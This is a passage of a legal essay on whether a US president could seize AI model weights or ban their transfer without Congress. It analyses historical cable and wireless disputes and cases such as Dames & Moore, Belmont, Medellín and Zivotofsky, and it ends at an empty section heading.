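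Judges have since relaxed the test a little. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014), a case about filling government posts while the Senate is away, the Supreme Court wrote that a practice can matter even if people dispute its nature or its age. But the Court also looked closely at the practice itself. It accepted the general power but ruled against President Obama, who had filled posts during a three-day break, because presidents had a long record of doing so during longer breaks and almost none during very short ones. A court would likewise ask whether earlier presidents had done something close to seizing weights, and a record of general activity in foreign affairs would not be enough.

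### Cables on the beach

*The Reconstruction of Federalism* (Swett, 2022) uses archival records to trace the cable disputes, which began in late 1868, when a company was planning to land a telegraph cable on the American coast. The company held a French government concession that gave it a 20-year monopoly on telegraph traffic between France and the United States. In March 1869 the Massachusetts legislature approved a landing at Duxbury, but Congress adjourned in April without passing any law on foreign cables. The *Great Eastern*, the ship laying the cable, was due in July, and the *New York Sun* expected the navy to turn it back at the three-mile limit.

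President Grant let the cable land in return for the company's promise to give up its monopoly, accept the terms of a bill that had passed only the Senate, and obey any rules Congress made later. Some critics accused Grant of presuming to guess the will of Congress. In 1875 he told Congress that until it acted, he would enforce his own list of conditions, including that foreign governments give American cables the same access and that cable companies not merge with their rivals. According to Swett, most later administrations followed Grant's list.

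Presidential control over the landing of foreign cables is the best evidence a president could offer of a historical gloss on executive power over exports or anything close to them. The practice lasted about half a century. Congress knew about it because Grant had announced it, yet passed no general law of its own for decades. In 1898 the acting attorney general, John Richards, advised that the president could control cable landings where Congress had not legislated.

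The record has weaknesses, however. Grant presented himself as filling in for Congress. His main objection was to the French monopoly, and he was also asserting federal authority against Massachusetts. His secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, wrote that control belonged to "the government of the United States", without saying which part of it. Congress also licensed several companies' cables by statute in the 1860s and 1870s. And refusing to let a company land a physical cable on American territory is quite different from telling an American company what it may send out, and even more different from taking its property.

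Courts finally examined the practice in a dispute over a cable to Brazil. In 1920 Western Union, an American company, was laying a line from Miami Beach to Barbados, where it would join a British company's line. Brazil had given the British company a monopoly that shut American companies out of direct service. President Wilson forbade the landing and sent naval vessels to prevent it, so Western Union had to leave the end of its cable on a buoy a little over three nautical miles offshore. The navy also stopped the company from running a cable between Miami and Miami Beach, which the company said it needed for its Key West service regardless of the Barbados line. *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (1922), George Grafton Wilson's comment in an international law journal, reprints letters that record the orders.

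Western Union then proposed to reach Barbados through its existing cables to Cuba. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York for an injunction against both plans. Judge Augustus Hand refused in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1921).

Fifteen years before *Curtiss-Wright*, Hand rejected an argument much like Sutherland's. He reasoned that the president did not necessarily hold all the usual powers of a sovereign nation just because the United States did. Congress could regulate cables under its power over foreign commerce, and its failure to do so did not prove that another branch could. Hand also worried that a president who could keep out a cable without a statute could keep out opium, or silk or steel that might depress American wages.

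Hand did accept that the president could repel forces approaching the country with an apparent hostile purpose, even without a declaration of war. If an attack seemed imminent, courts would leave it to the president to judge the danger and how to meet it. But nobody had suggested that Western Union was hostile. Hand also saw no authority for the view that a president could seize cables without a statute, even in wartime, though he left open whether a president could seize cables in the field of military operations.

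On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921). The judges observed that Congress had sometimes licensed cables, presidents had sometimes done so, and companies had sometimes laid them without a permit. They thought that "no practice has been established sufficient" to support the president's claim. They were also inclined to think that an existing statute on telegraph lines already gave Western Union the right to land the cable.

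The Supreme Court never settled the matter. While the case was pending there, Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act on May 27, 1921. Its text, *Landing and operation of submarine cables in the United States*, forbids anyone to land or operate a cable connecting the United States with a foreign country without a written licence from the president. The lower courts had ruled that presidents had not gained this power by using it. The Supreme Court later reversed them with the consent of both sides, so their rulings don't bind anyone, but they are still the most direct judicial answer to that question.

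The Act is poor evidence that the president already had the control it gave him, especially since Congress passed it just after two courts had ruled against him. A president's lawyers could still reply that Congress granted the control he had claimed, and they could cite George Grafton Wilson, who described the Act as in line with long practice. But Wilson conceded that officials had not always ruled consistently.

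### Wireless stations in 1914

The wireless dispute comes closer to a seizure. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, the United States declared itself neutral, and Wilson feared that wireless operators on American soil would help one side by relaying messages. On August 5 he prohibited all radio stations from handling "messages of an unneutral nature". The Wireless Age, a trade magazine, printed the order as *Wilson's Proclamation* (1914). The order refers only to "authority vested in me to establish regulations on the subject" and names no statute. The navy sent censors to the main stations.

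The American Marconi company resisted. Its president, John Griggs, a former US attorney general, asked the navy what law allowed the censorship. In a letter in The Wireless Age's *The Censorship of Messages* (1914), Griggs pointed out that Congress had recently passed laws on wireless and had not forbidden messages to countries at war. He argued that only a government that was itself at war could impose a censor.

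On September 2 the company's station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, relayed a message from a British cruiser asking someone in New York for supplies and newspapers. The navy demanded an explanation and threatened to close the station. Griggs answered, in The Wireless Age's *The Censorship Situation* (1914), that the Radio Act of 1912 put wireless under the Department of Commerce and that the navy had no power to close any station.

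Attorney General Thomas Gregory disagreed. He advised that if the president believed a company's conduct endangered relations with other countries, the president had a duty to protect those relations and, "in the absence of any statutory restrictions," could choose the department to do it. Gregory said the president could have the navy "close down, or take charge of and operate" the station. *The President as Executor of the Law of Nations*, on the legal website ChanRobles, reprints the passage.

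According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), Marconi then asked a court to stop the navy. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, and the company did not appeal. The navy closed Siasconset on September 24 and let it reopen on January 16, 1915.

This episode is the most useful one for a president who wants to seize weights. The country was at peace, the property was private and on American soil, and the president interfered with it for reasons of foreign affairs. Gregory's two options also correspond to shutting a model down and taking custody of it.

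The navy used the second option at stations in Tuckerton, New Jersey, and Sayville, Long Island, which both exchanged messages with Germany. At Tuckerton it paid for upkeep, sent 13,789 paid messages in about eight months, and held the surplus of nearly $39,000 in trust because ownership was in dispute. At Sayville it gave the revenue to the owners. A government could run a model for its developer in much the same way, deciding who may use it and passing on the income.

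But the takeovers don't show what a president may do without Congress, because Congress had provided for them. The Radio Act required every station's licence to let the president close the station or take it over in time of "war or public peril or disaster", with compensation. The State Department's *Control over wireless telegraphy* lists Wilson's order of September 5, 1914, on high-powered stations, and in that order he cited the Act, though it is debatable whether a war between other countries was a "public peril". He cited it again in the State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), when he took control of radio stations after Congress declared war on Germany.

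That leaves the August order and the closing of Siasconset. Gregory defended the closing on constitutional grounds, but he was advising the president he worked for, and no judge ruled on his argument. Griggs also questioned the practice in his letters.

Later government lawyers kept making the claim but preferred to have a statute. In the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), written six months before Pearl Harbor, Charles Fahy found clear authority over radio in the Communications Act of 1934. No statute gave similar power over cables, but Fahy believed the president could censor them as commander in chief during an unlimited national emergency. He did not mention Hand's ruling, and he called legislation "desirable to put the matter beyond doubt".

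### Refused powers and government secrets

It is much harder to infer consent from Congress's silence when Congress has already refused to grant the power. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government wanted to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justices Byron White and Thurgood Marshall relied on the fact that Congress had rejected a proposal in 1917 to let the president prohibit the publication of defence information in wartime. Marshall thought that a court should not give the president a power that Congress had declined to give him. Lawyers for an AI company would therefore search for any failed bill that would have let a president take weights.

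*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) looks more helpful to a president. The Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority to classify national security information, and to decide who may see it, comes from his role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. But the case involved the government's own secrets. A worker at a submarine base had lost his job after the navy denied him a security clearance. A developer's weights belong to the developer, unless it trained the model on classified data or built it under a government contract. Even then, the president's claim would be stronger over the secrets in the model than over the rest.

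### How far the record goes

The cable practice gives a president an arguable case for a transfer ban if Congress has not legislated on the subject. For about 50 years, presidents openly controlled an important channel between the United States and foreign countries, mostly without a general statute. A modern judge applying the looser approach of *Noel Canning* might give this practice more weight than the judges of 1921 did. But Congress has since passed detailed laws on technology exports, so a president could seldom say that it had been silent.

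The record for seizure falls far short of Frankfurter's test. It consists of one wireless station that the navy kept closed for less than four months and two takeovers that Congress had already provided for. All three happened under one president during one foreign war. Frankfurter found three seizures in 1941 that resembled Truman's more closely than any of these resembles a seizure of weights, and he did not think they were enough.

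A president might do better to rely on the exception Hand recognised for an imminent attack, which doesn't require evidence of past practice and would let the president judge the danger himself. But Hand was writing about forces "coming to this country", and hackers can copy a weight file without leaving China, so the exception may not cover them.

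## Can foreign-affairs power take property that Americans own inside the United States?

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the best modern precedent for a president who wants to override Americans' property rights at home for a foreign-policy purpose without asking Congress. The Supreme Court allowed the government to cancel an American company's hold on Iranian bank assets and to halt the company's lawsuit against Iran. President Carter had promised both in the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, although no statute authorised a president to halt the lawsuit.

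But the company lost only its means of collecting a debt from a foreign government. A developer whose weights the government seized would lose something it had made and owned outright.

### An unpaid bill in Tehran

Iranian militants took over the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and held its staff hostage. Ten days later, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings in foreign-owned property. The Treasury announced that court orders against those assets would be invalid without a licence, which it could revoke at any time. It then licensed creditors to sue Iran and obtain attachments, which are court orders that hold a defendant's property in case the plaintiff wins.

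Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, sued on December 19. A subsidiary had agreed to study sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had ended the contract that June, and the firm said Iran still owed it $3,436,694.30 plus interest. A federal court in California attached the property of several Iranian banks.

The United States and Iran reached their agreement on January 19, 1981. It is known as the Algiers Accords because Algeria mediated. Iran released the hostages the next day. In return, the United States promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts, cancel their attachments, and arrange for Iranian assets held by American banks to be transferred by July 19. A new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal would hear the claims instead. A billion dollars of the Iranian money would go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the Tribunal's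 awards.

Carter's orders cancelled the attachments and told the banks to send the Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five weeks later President Reagan confirmed those orders and suspended every claim the Tribunal might hear. Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case and begun trying to collect from Iranian property in Washington State. In April it sued the federal government to stop the orders. The Supreme Court heard the case on June 24 and ruled for the government on July 2. It moved quickly because missing the July deadline could have put the United States in breach of the agreement.

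### What Congress had authorised and what it had only accepted

Justice William Rehnquist, who had clerked for Jackson during the steel case, wrote the Court's opinion. He treated the attachments and the lawsuits separately, and only the attachments were covered by a statute.

IEEPA allows a president to "nullify" rights in foreign property and to "compel" its transfer. Dames & Moore argued that Carter could only keep the freeze or lift it. Rehnquist answered that frozen assets give a president a "bargaining chip" in dealing with a hostile country, and that creditors could use up those assets if their attachments survived. Congress had authorised Carter to cancel the attachments, so his power was at its strongest under Jackson's test.

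This part of the decision gives little support to a president who wants to seize weights, because the assets belonged to Iran. Foreign states and citizens normally have no property interest in an American developer's weights. A Chinese company that had signed a contract to buy them might have one, and the president could then probably cancel the sale. But the Supreme Court accepted in a footnote that IEEPA gives a president no power to take title to the assets. A president might still cite Carter's order to the banks as a precedent for temporary custody, though the Federal Reserve was holding Iran's money while it was being returned to Iran.

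The suspension of the lawsuits was harder to justify. A suit for an unpaid bill is about whether the defendant owes money and does not concern any particular property, so Rehnquist concluded that IEEPA did not cover it. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which directs presidents to use whatever means they think necessary, short of war, to free Americans unjustly imprisoned by a foreign government. Rehnquist was reluctant to rely on that Act because Congress had passed it in response to countries that refused to recognise the citizenship of naturalised Americans, whereas Iran had taken its hostages because they were American.

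The Court upheld the suspension anyway, mainly because presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799. They made at least 80 such agreements between 1817 and 1917 and at least ten more after 1952, including one with China for $80 million. These were executive agreements, which a president makes without the Senate's consent.

Congress had also helped carry out the settlements. In 1949 it set up a commission to distribute the money, and it later wrote a formula for dividing up China's payment. After the executive branch agreed in 1973 to settle more than $105 million in claims against Czechoslovakia for $20.5 million, Congress passed a law requiring a new negotiation. Because Congress had shown that it would act against a settlement it disliked, the Court could more reasonably treat its silence about other settlements as consent. The evidence for historical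 gloss is far stronger here than in the cable and wireless disputes.

Rehnquist also wrote that Congress cannot foresee every crisis, and that when it passes laws closely related to a problem, it may "invite" a president to act on his own responsibility. A president seizing weights would probably quote this passage more than any other in the opinion, since Congress has passed many laws to keep technology from China. But in the earlier steel case, Justice Frankfurter treated Congress's limited seizure laws as a reason to deny Truman the power to seize the mills.

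The two opinions can be reconciled. Rehnquist said that related laws could invite presidential action at least where Congress had shown no contrary intent and had a history of accepting similar conduct. Truman could meet neither condition. In both cases the Court treated rejected bills as evidence of what Congress intended. Congress had refused to give presidents a seizure power before 1952, which hurt Truman, and had refused to restrict executive agreements in the 1970s, which helped Carter and Reagan. A president seizing weights would have to show that Congress had accepted similar seizures, and the record contains almost no examples.

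Rehnquist gave two further reasons for upholding the suspension. First, the claimants had received in return access to the Tribunal, which might award them money and could overcome some obstacles they would have faced in American courts. Second, Congress had held hearings on the agreement and had not passed even a resolution against it. Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow, writing that the Court was not laying down general guidelines or deciding that a president has "plenary power to settle claims".

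### A Russian deposit and an insurer's leftovers

Rehnquist relied partly on Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 agreement with the Soviet Union, which led to two Supreme Court cases about assets in New York. Those cases are the closest the Court has come to letting a president take property inside the United States by executive agreement alone.

Before 1918 a Russian company, the Petrograd Metal Works, deposited money with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The Soviet government then nationalised the company and claimed its assets everywhere. When Roosevelt recognised that government in November 1933, Maxim Litvinov, its foreign minister, signed over to the United States the amounts that Americans owed it. This transfer, the Litvinov Assignment, was meant to prepare a settlement of claims between the two countries. Belmont had died by then, and his executors refused to hand over the deposit.

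Two lower courts sided with the executors. The appeals court reasoned that enforcing a Soviet confiscation would violate New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Justice Sutherland, writing a few months after *Curtiss-Wright*, again called the president the "sole organ" of the government in foreign relations. He held that the agreement did not need the Senate's consent and that no state policy could override it.

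But the executors lost none of their own property. They were holding a depositor's money and had to pay it to somebody. Justice Harlan Stone, who agreed with the result but not with Sutherland's reasoning, pointed out that paying the United States put no new burden on them. Sutherland dismissed the Fifth Amendment objection because, as far as the record showed, only the Russian company's rights were affected. He wrote that the Court could consider Americans' rights later if it turned out that those had been affected too.

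Five years later, in *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court applied the same agreement to the First Russian Insurance Company. The insurer had kept assets in New York to cover its business there. The state's superintendent of insurance had more than $1 million left after paying all claims from that business. New York's courts wanted the money to go first to the company's foreign creditors, but the Supreme Court awarded it to the federal government.

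These creditors did have a stake in the money, so *Pink* went further than *Belmont*. But the Court assumed they were not American citizens, and held that the government could put its own claims and those of Americans ahead of theirs. Justice Douglas, who wrote the opinion, called the settlement of claims "a modest implied power" that helped the president recognise foreign governments. Douglas voted against Truman ten years later, so he evidently did not think *Pink* gave presidents a general power to take Americans' property.

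### An enemy's timber

The Court had required more of the government in an earlier case about the property of an actual enemy. In the spring of 1812, an embargo stopped an American ship from taking a British-owned cargo to England, so it went to New Bedford, Massachusetts. The United States declared war on Britain in June. The crew floated the cargo's pine timber into a creek, and in November the owners' agent sold the cargo to an American named Armitz Brown. The following April, a federal attorney asked a court to condemn the timber as enemy property.

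The government lost *Brown v. United States* in the Supreme Court in 1814. Chief Justice Marshall assumed for the sake of argument that the timber still counted as British despite its sale to Brown. He accepted that a country at war may confiscate enemy property on its own soil. But he held that declaring war does not by itself confiscate anything, and that Congress must decide whether to confiscate enemy property because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules about captures "on land and water".

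The government's side argued that the executive, in waging war, could seize whatever the law of nations allowed. Marshall replied that the law of nations leaves each country a policy choice, since the enemy will probably treat American property the same way. He therefore considered the question "proper for the consideration of the legislature, not of the executive or judiciary".

*Brown* has two weaknesses as a precedent against a president. First, the Court never had to rule on a presidential order, because the attorney had acted on his own view of his duty and there was no evidence that President Madison had ordered or approved the seizure. Second, the timber posed no danger where it was, while a president seizing weights would claim to be preventing harm. Justice Joseph Story, dissenting, also thought that the power to fight a war included the power to seize the enemy's property. Still,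 Marshall's reasoning plainly applies to the executive. If a president needs an act of Congress to confiscate an enemy's timber during a declared war, he would seem to need one at least as much to take an American company's weights in peacetime.

### A death sentence in Texas

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to extend the claims-settlement cases to a presidential order to state courts. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row for murder in Texas. The police had not told him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate. Mexico brought a case before the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to carry out the ruling, and Texas refused.

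Bush had a respectable foreign-policy reason. International law required the United States to comply with the international ruling, and Americans abroad benefited from the same treaty. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged this but ruled against the president because the treaties involved did not turn the ruling into domestic law, and the president could not do so without Congress. Roberts described the claims-settlement cases as covering "a narrow set of circumstances," namely agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. The government could not cite any earlier presidential order to state courts like Bush's.

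A president could try to distinguish *Medellín* on the ground that Bush was interfering with state criminal law, which the states guard closely, whereas an order to seize weights need not displace any state's policy. But Roberts also required a past practice matching the power the president claimed, and a president seizing weights would, like Bush, have difficulty showing one.

| Case | Property or right affected | Foreign state party to a settlement? | What Congress had done | Result for the government |
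|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown* (1814) | Timber treated as British | No | Declared war but not authorised confiscation | Lost |
| *Belmont* (1937) | Deposit of a nationalised Russian company | Yes, the Soviet Union | Passed no statute that the Court relied on | Won |
| *Pink* (1942) | A nationalised Russian insurer's assets, claimed by foreign creditors | Yes, the Soviet Union | Later provided for a commissioner to decide Americans' claims | Won |
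| Steel seizure (1952) | American companies' mills | No | Set other procedures and declined to grant a seizure power | Lost |
| *Dames & Moore* (1981), attachments | An American firm's revocable hold on Iranian assets | Yes, Iran | Authorised the cancellation in IEEPA | Won |
| *Dames & Moore* (1981), lawsuits | An American firm's claim against Iran | Yes, Iran | Accepted similar settlements for many years | Won |
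| *Medellín* (2008) | No property; Texas's rules on reopening convictions | No | Passed no law to carry out the international ruling | Lost |

In these cases the government won whenever a foreign state was party to a settlement and lost whenever none was. Seven results are too few to prove a rule, and in every case the government won, it was also true that the property it took or redirected had a foreign owner or that the American's right was a claim against a foreign state or its assets.

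### Seizing weights without an agreement

Suppose a president learns that Chinese intelligence officers are planning to steal an AI model and orders federal officers to take the weights. Americans own the weights, and no agreement with a foreign government covers them, so the order would belong beside Truman's in the table.

The president's lawyers could still quote Rehnquist on the crises that Congress cannot foresee, and they would have a point if the method of theft were new or the warning very short. They could add that *Dames & Moore* let a president alter an American company's case in American courts because of a danger to Americans abroad. But without an international agreement, the president would not be settling any dispute. The developer would receive no substitute for its weights, and a court would find no long practice of similar seizures from which to infer that Congress had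 consented.

If China stole the weights, it might gain an interest in the stolen copy that would bring that copy under IEEPA. At most, this would help the government go after the stolen copy, for example on an American server that the thieves had rented. The developer's own copy would still have no foreign owner, and it would be odd if the theft gave China an interest in it.

### Seizing weights under an agreement with China

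Suppose the United States and China agree to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and other countries. Each government will hold the weights of any model that can break into well-defended networks and let the other's inspectors check that it is doing so. The president signs the agreement without asking Congress or the Senate, and orders American developers to hand over their weights.

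This order would be closer to the cases the government won. Negotiating with China is the president's job, and *Belmont* shows that he can make some binding agreements without the Senate. If a court released the weights, the United States might break a commitment to another state, a risk that concerned Sutherland in 1937 and that the Court faced again in 1981. American developers would also get something in return, since their Chinese rivals would be under the same restriction. Congress would know about the agreement, because a 1972 law requires the executive to send it the text of significant executive agreements. If Congress held hearings and let the agreement stand, the president could cite its silence, as Rehnquist did.

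The order would still fall short, mainly because weights are not a claim against anyone. A company owed money in Tehran may need its government's help to collect anything, and the Supreme Court noted that American claimants encouraged many of the old settlements for that reason. A developer's model is already valuable without the government's help, so the developer would be giving up a working asset to help the government keep an agreement about something else.

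*Belmont* and *Pink* also dealt with a conflict between a president's agreement and one state's policy. They didn't hold that an executive agreement could override an act of Congress or a constitutional right. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned the trials of American civilians on bases abroad, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution's limits.

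In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the government tried to enforce an executive agreement with Canada that restricted imports of seed potatoes. An appeals court held the agreement void, partly because the president had not followed the procedure that a statute required and partly because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds, so the appeals court's reasoning has limited authority. But a lawyer for an AI developer would cite it against an agreement about who may hold or sell models.

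The danger that Jackson described in the steel case also arises here. If a president cannot take a company's property on his own authority, he should not be able to gain that power by persuading a foreign government to ask for it. A defender of the order could answer that every settlement of claims carries this danger to some degree, since the president gives up Americans' rights in exchange for something the country wants. That is true, and it may be why the Court kept the power narrow and looked so hard for signs that Congress had consented. A president with a serious agreement would do better to ask Congress for a statute. Even a treaty approved by the Senate might need one under *Medellín*.

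The agreement is also poorly suited to keeping weights from China, because the suspected thief would be the other party to it. It would work better against open publication or theft by a third country than against Chinese spies. Negotiating it would take months, so it could not help a president whose officials had just found hackers inside a developer's network.

*Dames & Moore* would give a president firmer support for settling a developer's claim against a foreign government than for seizing the developer's weights. If Chinese agents had stolen a model and its developer had sued China for damages, the president could probably settle the claim as part of a wider deal, even over the developer's objections. The settlement would end the lawsuit without taking the developer's weights.

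### When the government would have to pay

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government owes compensation for a taking even when the taking is lawful. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court said it was too early to decide whether suspending the lawsuits was a taking. But it confirmed that the firm could raise that question under the Tucker Act in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government. The Court added that an owner must have a reasonable and certain way to obtain payment at the time of a taking. Justice Lewis Powell, writing separately, said the government must pay when it uses a few people's lawful claims as bargaining chips for the whole country.

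That partly answers Douglas's objection that the president cannot take property because he cannot raise the money to pay for it. Congress has already provided a court for such claims and, since the steel case, a permanent fund for paying judgments. But the right to be paid does not give the president the power to take. If a seizure were unlawful, the developer would ask a judge to order the weights returned, as the steel companies did with their mills. The developer might have trouble getting compensation, since courts have generally required the government to pay only for takings that were authorised.

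If the seizure were lawful, the developer's right to compensation would depend largely on what the government did with the weights. If officials moved them to a federal building and deleted the company's copies, the government would almost certainly owe compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it physically takes, just as it must for land. Weights are information, but the Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. Taking control of the encryption keys would probably require compensation too, if it stopped the company from running its model. A transfer ban usually would not, because the company could still use the weights and sell access to most customers.

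A developer might have already given up its right to compensation. The Court held that Dames & Moore could not claim compensation for its cancelled attachments, because the firm had obtained them under a licence that the Treasury could revoke. A company that trained a model under a federal contract allowing the government to take custody could also be unable to claim compensation. Powell disagreed with the Court on this point, and thought that making the licence revocable might itself have been a taking.

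The government could also argue that it owes nothing for property it destroys to keep it from an enemy. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil terminals belonging to American companies. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the owners had no right to compensation. Officials who deleted a weight file while hackers were copying it would have a similar argument, although they would not be acting on a battlefield. If they kept the file and used the model themselves, the case would be closer to the army's taking of river steamers during the Civil War, for which the government had to pay.

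A developer would have less chance of being paid if the president had settled its claim against China. In 1983 the Claims Court ruled against Shanghai Power, an American company that had received less than half the value of its claim from the 1979 settlement with China. The developer of a seized model would have a much better case. Owners normally receive the market value of what the government took or, if the taking was temporary, a fair rent. Even a short seizure of a new model could be expensive, and the court might have to estimate the rent for a model that nobody had yet paid to use.

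## When can a president override Congress in foreign affairs?

A president can override an act of Congress only by using a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone. The leading example in foreign affairs is the power to recognise foreign governments and their borders, which the U.S. Supreme Court held belongs only to the president in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015).

A president who seized model weights might need the power to override Congress. Carter and Reagan did not have to defy Congress to settle the Tehran hostage crisis, because it had long accepted settlements of that kind. But if Congress had prescribed some other way to protect weights, a president who seized them could be acting against its will, as Truman was when he seized the steel mills.

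### A line in a passport

Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem in 2002 to American parents. The same year, Congress passed a law that let American citizens born in the city have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth. Presidents had recognised Israel since 1948 but had never accepted any country's claim to Jerusalem, so the State Department listed only the city. President George W. Bush signed the law but said that this part would interfere with his constitutional authority if it were mandatory. When Menachem's mother asked the embassy in Tel Aviv to list Israel, the clerks refused, and his parents sued.

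The government acknowledged that refusing to follow the statute put the president in the lowest of Jackson's three categories. He could win there only if his power was both "exclusive" and "conclusive", meaning that Congress had no share in it and his decision settled the matter. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, concluded that the president's power was both.

The Constitution doesn't mention recognition, so Kennedy inferred the power from several clauses. The president receives ambassadors, and in the eighteenth century receiving a country's ambassador meant accepting its government as lawful. Only the president can negotiate a treaty or send an ambassador, though the Senate must approve both, so Congress cannot open relations by itself. Kennedy added that other countries need a single answer about whether the United States considers them legitimate, and that a president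 can give one more easily than a legislature.

Presidents had also been deciding which foreign governments to recognise for two centuries. George Washington received revolutionary France's envoy in 1793 without consulting Congress. In 1818 Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, tried and failed to fund a diplomat to a South American government that President Monroe had not recognised. After Carter recognised the communist government in Beijing, Senator Jacob Javits said that Congress lacked the authority to restore official relations with Taiwan "even if it wanted to do so". Justice Kennedy conceded that some of the history supported the opposing view.

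He then held that the passport law interfered with this power because it forced the president to contradict his own position in an official document. Congress could still regulate passports in many other ways.

Kennedy kept the ruling narrow. Congress could still respond to a recognition decision it disliked by refusing to confirm an ambassador, imposing an embargo or even declaring war. So even in the case where the president prevailed over a statute, the Court assumed that Congress could control exports.

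The government had asked for much more, claiming "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers" for the president and citing the "sole organ" passage from *Curtiss-Wright*. Kennedy declined to go that far, writing that in foreign as in domestic matters "it is still the Legislative Branch, not the Executive Branch, that makes the law".

The Congressional Research Service report *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) warned that the Court's reasoning in that case could still help the executive in later disputes. That seems right, because Justice Kennedy relied partly on the president's unity, speed and secrecy, which are also advantages in dealing with Chinese hackers.

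### What the dissenters feared

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's open defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. He doubted that the president alone held the power to recognise countries. The Constitution lists receiving ambassadors among the president's duties, not his powers, and Alexander Hamilton had assured voters in the 1780s that this duty was "more a matter of dignity than of authority". Even Andrew Jackson and Abraham Lincoln, both assertive presidents, had been unsure whether they could recognise a country without Congress.

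Roberts also limited the use of historical gloss. In his view, Congress's acceptance of a practice matters when a president acts without a statute, but not when he acts against one. If he is right, even a long record of presidents seizing technology would not let a president ignore a law on how to protect it.

Roberts also objected that the passport law had nothing to do with recognition. The majority admitted that writing "Israel" in a passport was not a formal act of recognition. Its main concern was that foreigners would take it for one. Roberts called striking down the law for that reason an "international heckler's veto".

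Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Roberts and Alito, developed the same point. He argued that recognition is a legal commitment to other states, whereas listing a birthplace in a passport commits the country to nothing. The State Department already let Irish nationalists list "Belfast" instead of "United Kingdom", and nobody thought this withdrew recognition of British rule there. Scalia also showed that Congress had often passed laws based on its own view of a disputed territory. An 1800 trade law treated the whole island of Hispaniola as French while its status was in doubt, and a 1979 law lets Taiwan sue in American courts although the United States does not recognise it as a state.

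Scalia accepted that the majority's approach might produce a more effective foreign policy, "perhaps as effective as that of a monarchy". But he argued that judges who ask which branch can act with more unity will tend to choose the president, and that Congress will gradually lose powers the Constitution gave it.

The dissenters had the better argument about whether listing a birthplace amounts to recognition. But their disagreement with the majority has limited bearing on model weights, because both sides thought Congress could regulate trade with a foreign state whatever the president's policy towards it.

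### Whatever the Constitution left over

Justice Clarence Thomas proposed a much broader theory in a separate opinion. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", meaning those listed in the Constitution. Article II gives the president "the executive Power" without those two words. Thomas concluded that this phrase grants powers beyond those Article II lists, including what lawyers call residual powers, meaning every foreign-affairs power that the Constitution does not assign to someone else.

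To determine what the president's residual foreign affairs power includes, Thomas turned to writers the founders had read. John Locke distinguished the power to carry out laws at home from the power over war, peace and alliances, but thought the same people should hold both. William Blackstone and Montesquieu treated dealings with other countries as part of executive power. Thomas also relied heavily on Prakash and Ramsey's *The Executive Power over Foreign Affairs* (2001), citing it twelve times according to *Presidential Residual Power in Foreign Affairs*, a critique of his opinion. The critique objects that Thomas never defined a residual power.

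The theory does explain some things presidents have always done that no clause mentions, such as issuing passports, writing to foreign ministers and repelling sudden attacks. It also fits much of what George Washington did as president. He declared the country neutral in the war between Britain and France in 1793, and Congress applauded. Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, advised him that business with foreign nations was "executive altogether", except for matters the Constitution specially submitted to the Senate.

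Historians of the period have challenged the theory's basic premise. Curtis Bradley and Martin Flaherty argued in 2004 that the founders had no shared idea of which powers were executive by nature, and that they divided up foreign affairs through practical compromises, one power at a time. Flaherty's later *The Most Dangerous Branch Abroad* uses laws against torture as an example of what is at stake. The words "herein granted" are also weak evidence for so large a power, since a committee added them to Article I while polishing the wording in the Convention's last days.

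Julian Mortenson argues that "executive power" meant only the power to carry out laws, and that the term for all the Crown's powers together was "royal prerogative." In a Georgetown law journal note, Martinez (2021) adopts this reading and concludes that the president has only the foreign-affairs powers that Article II lists.

Wurman (2020) points out that no opponent of the Constitution mentioned a residual grant of power during the ratification debates. This is strong evidence against it, because those opponents were looking for signs of a king and had good reason to publicise such a grant. But Wurman doubts that the narrowest reading can account for early practice, and prefers a middle position that gives the president less power in foreign affairs than Thomas would.

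The critics seem right to me about what voters understood, and Prakash and Ramsey have a fair point about Washington's conduct. No majority of the Supreme Court has had to choose between these views. Kennedy expressly left the question open because he could derive the recognition power from more specific clauses.

### Exports and property under the generous theory

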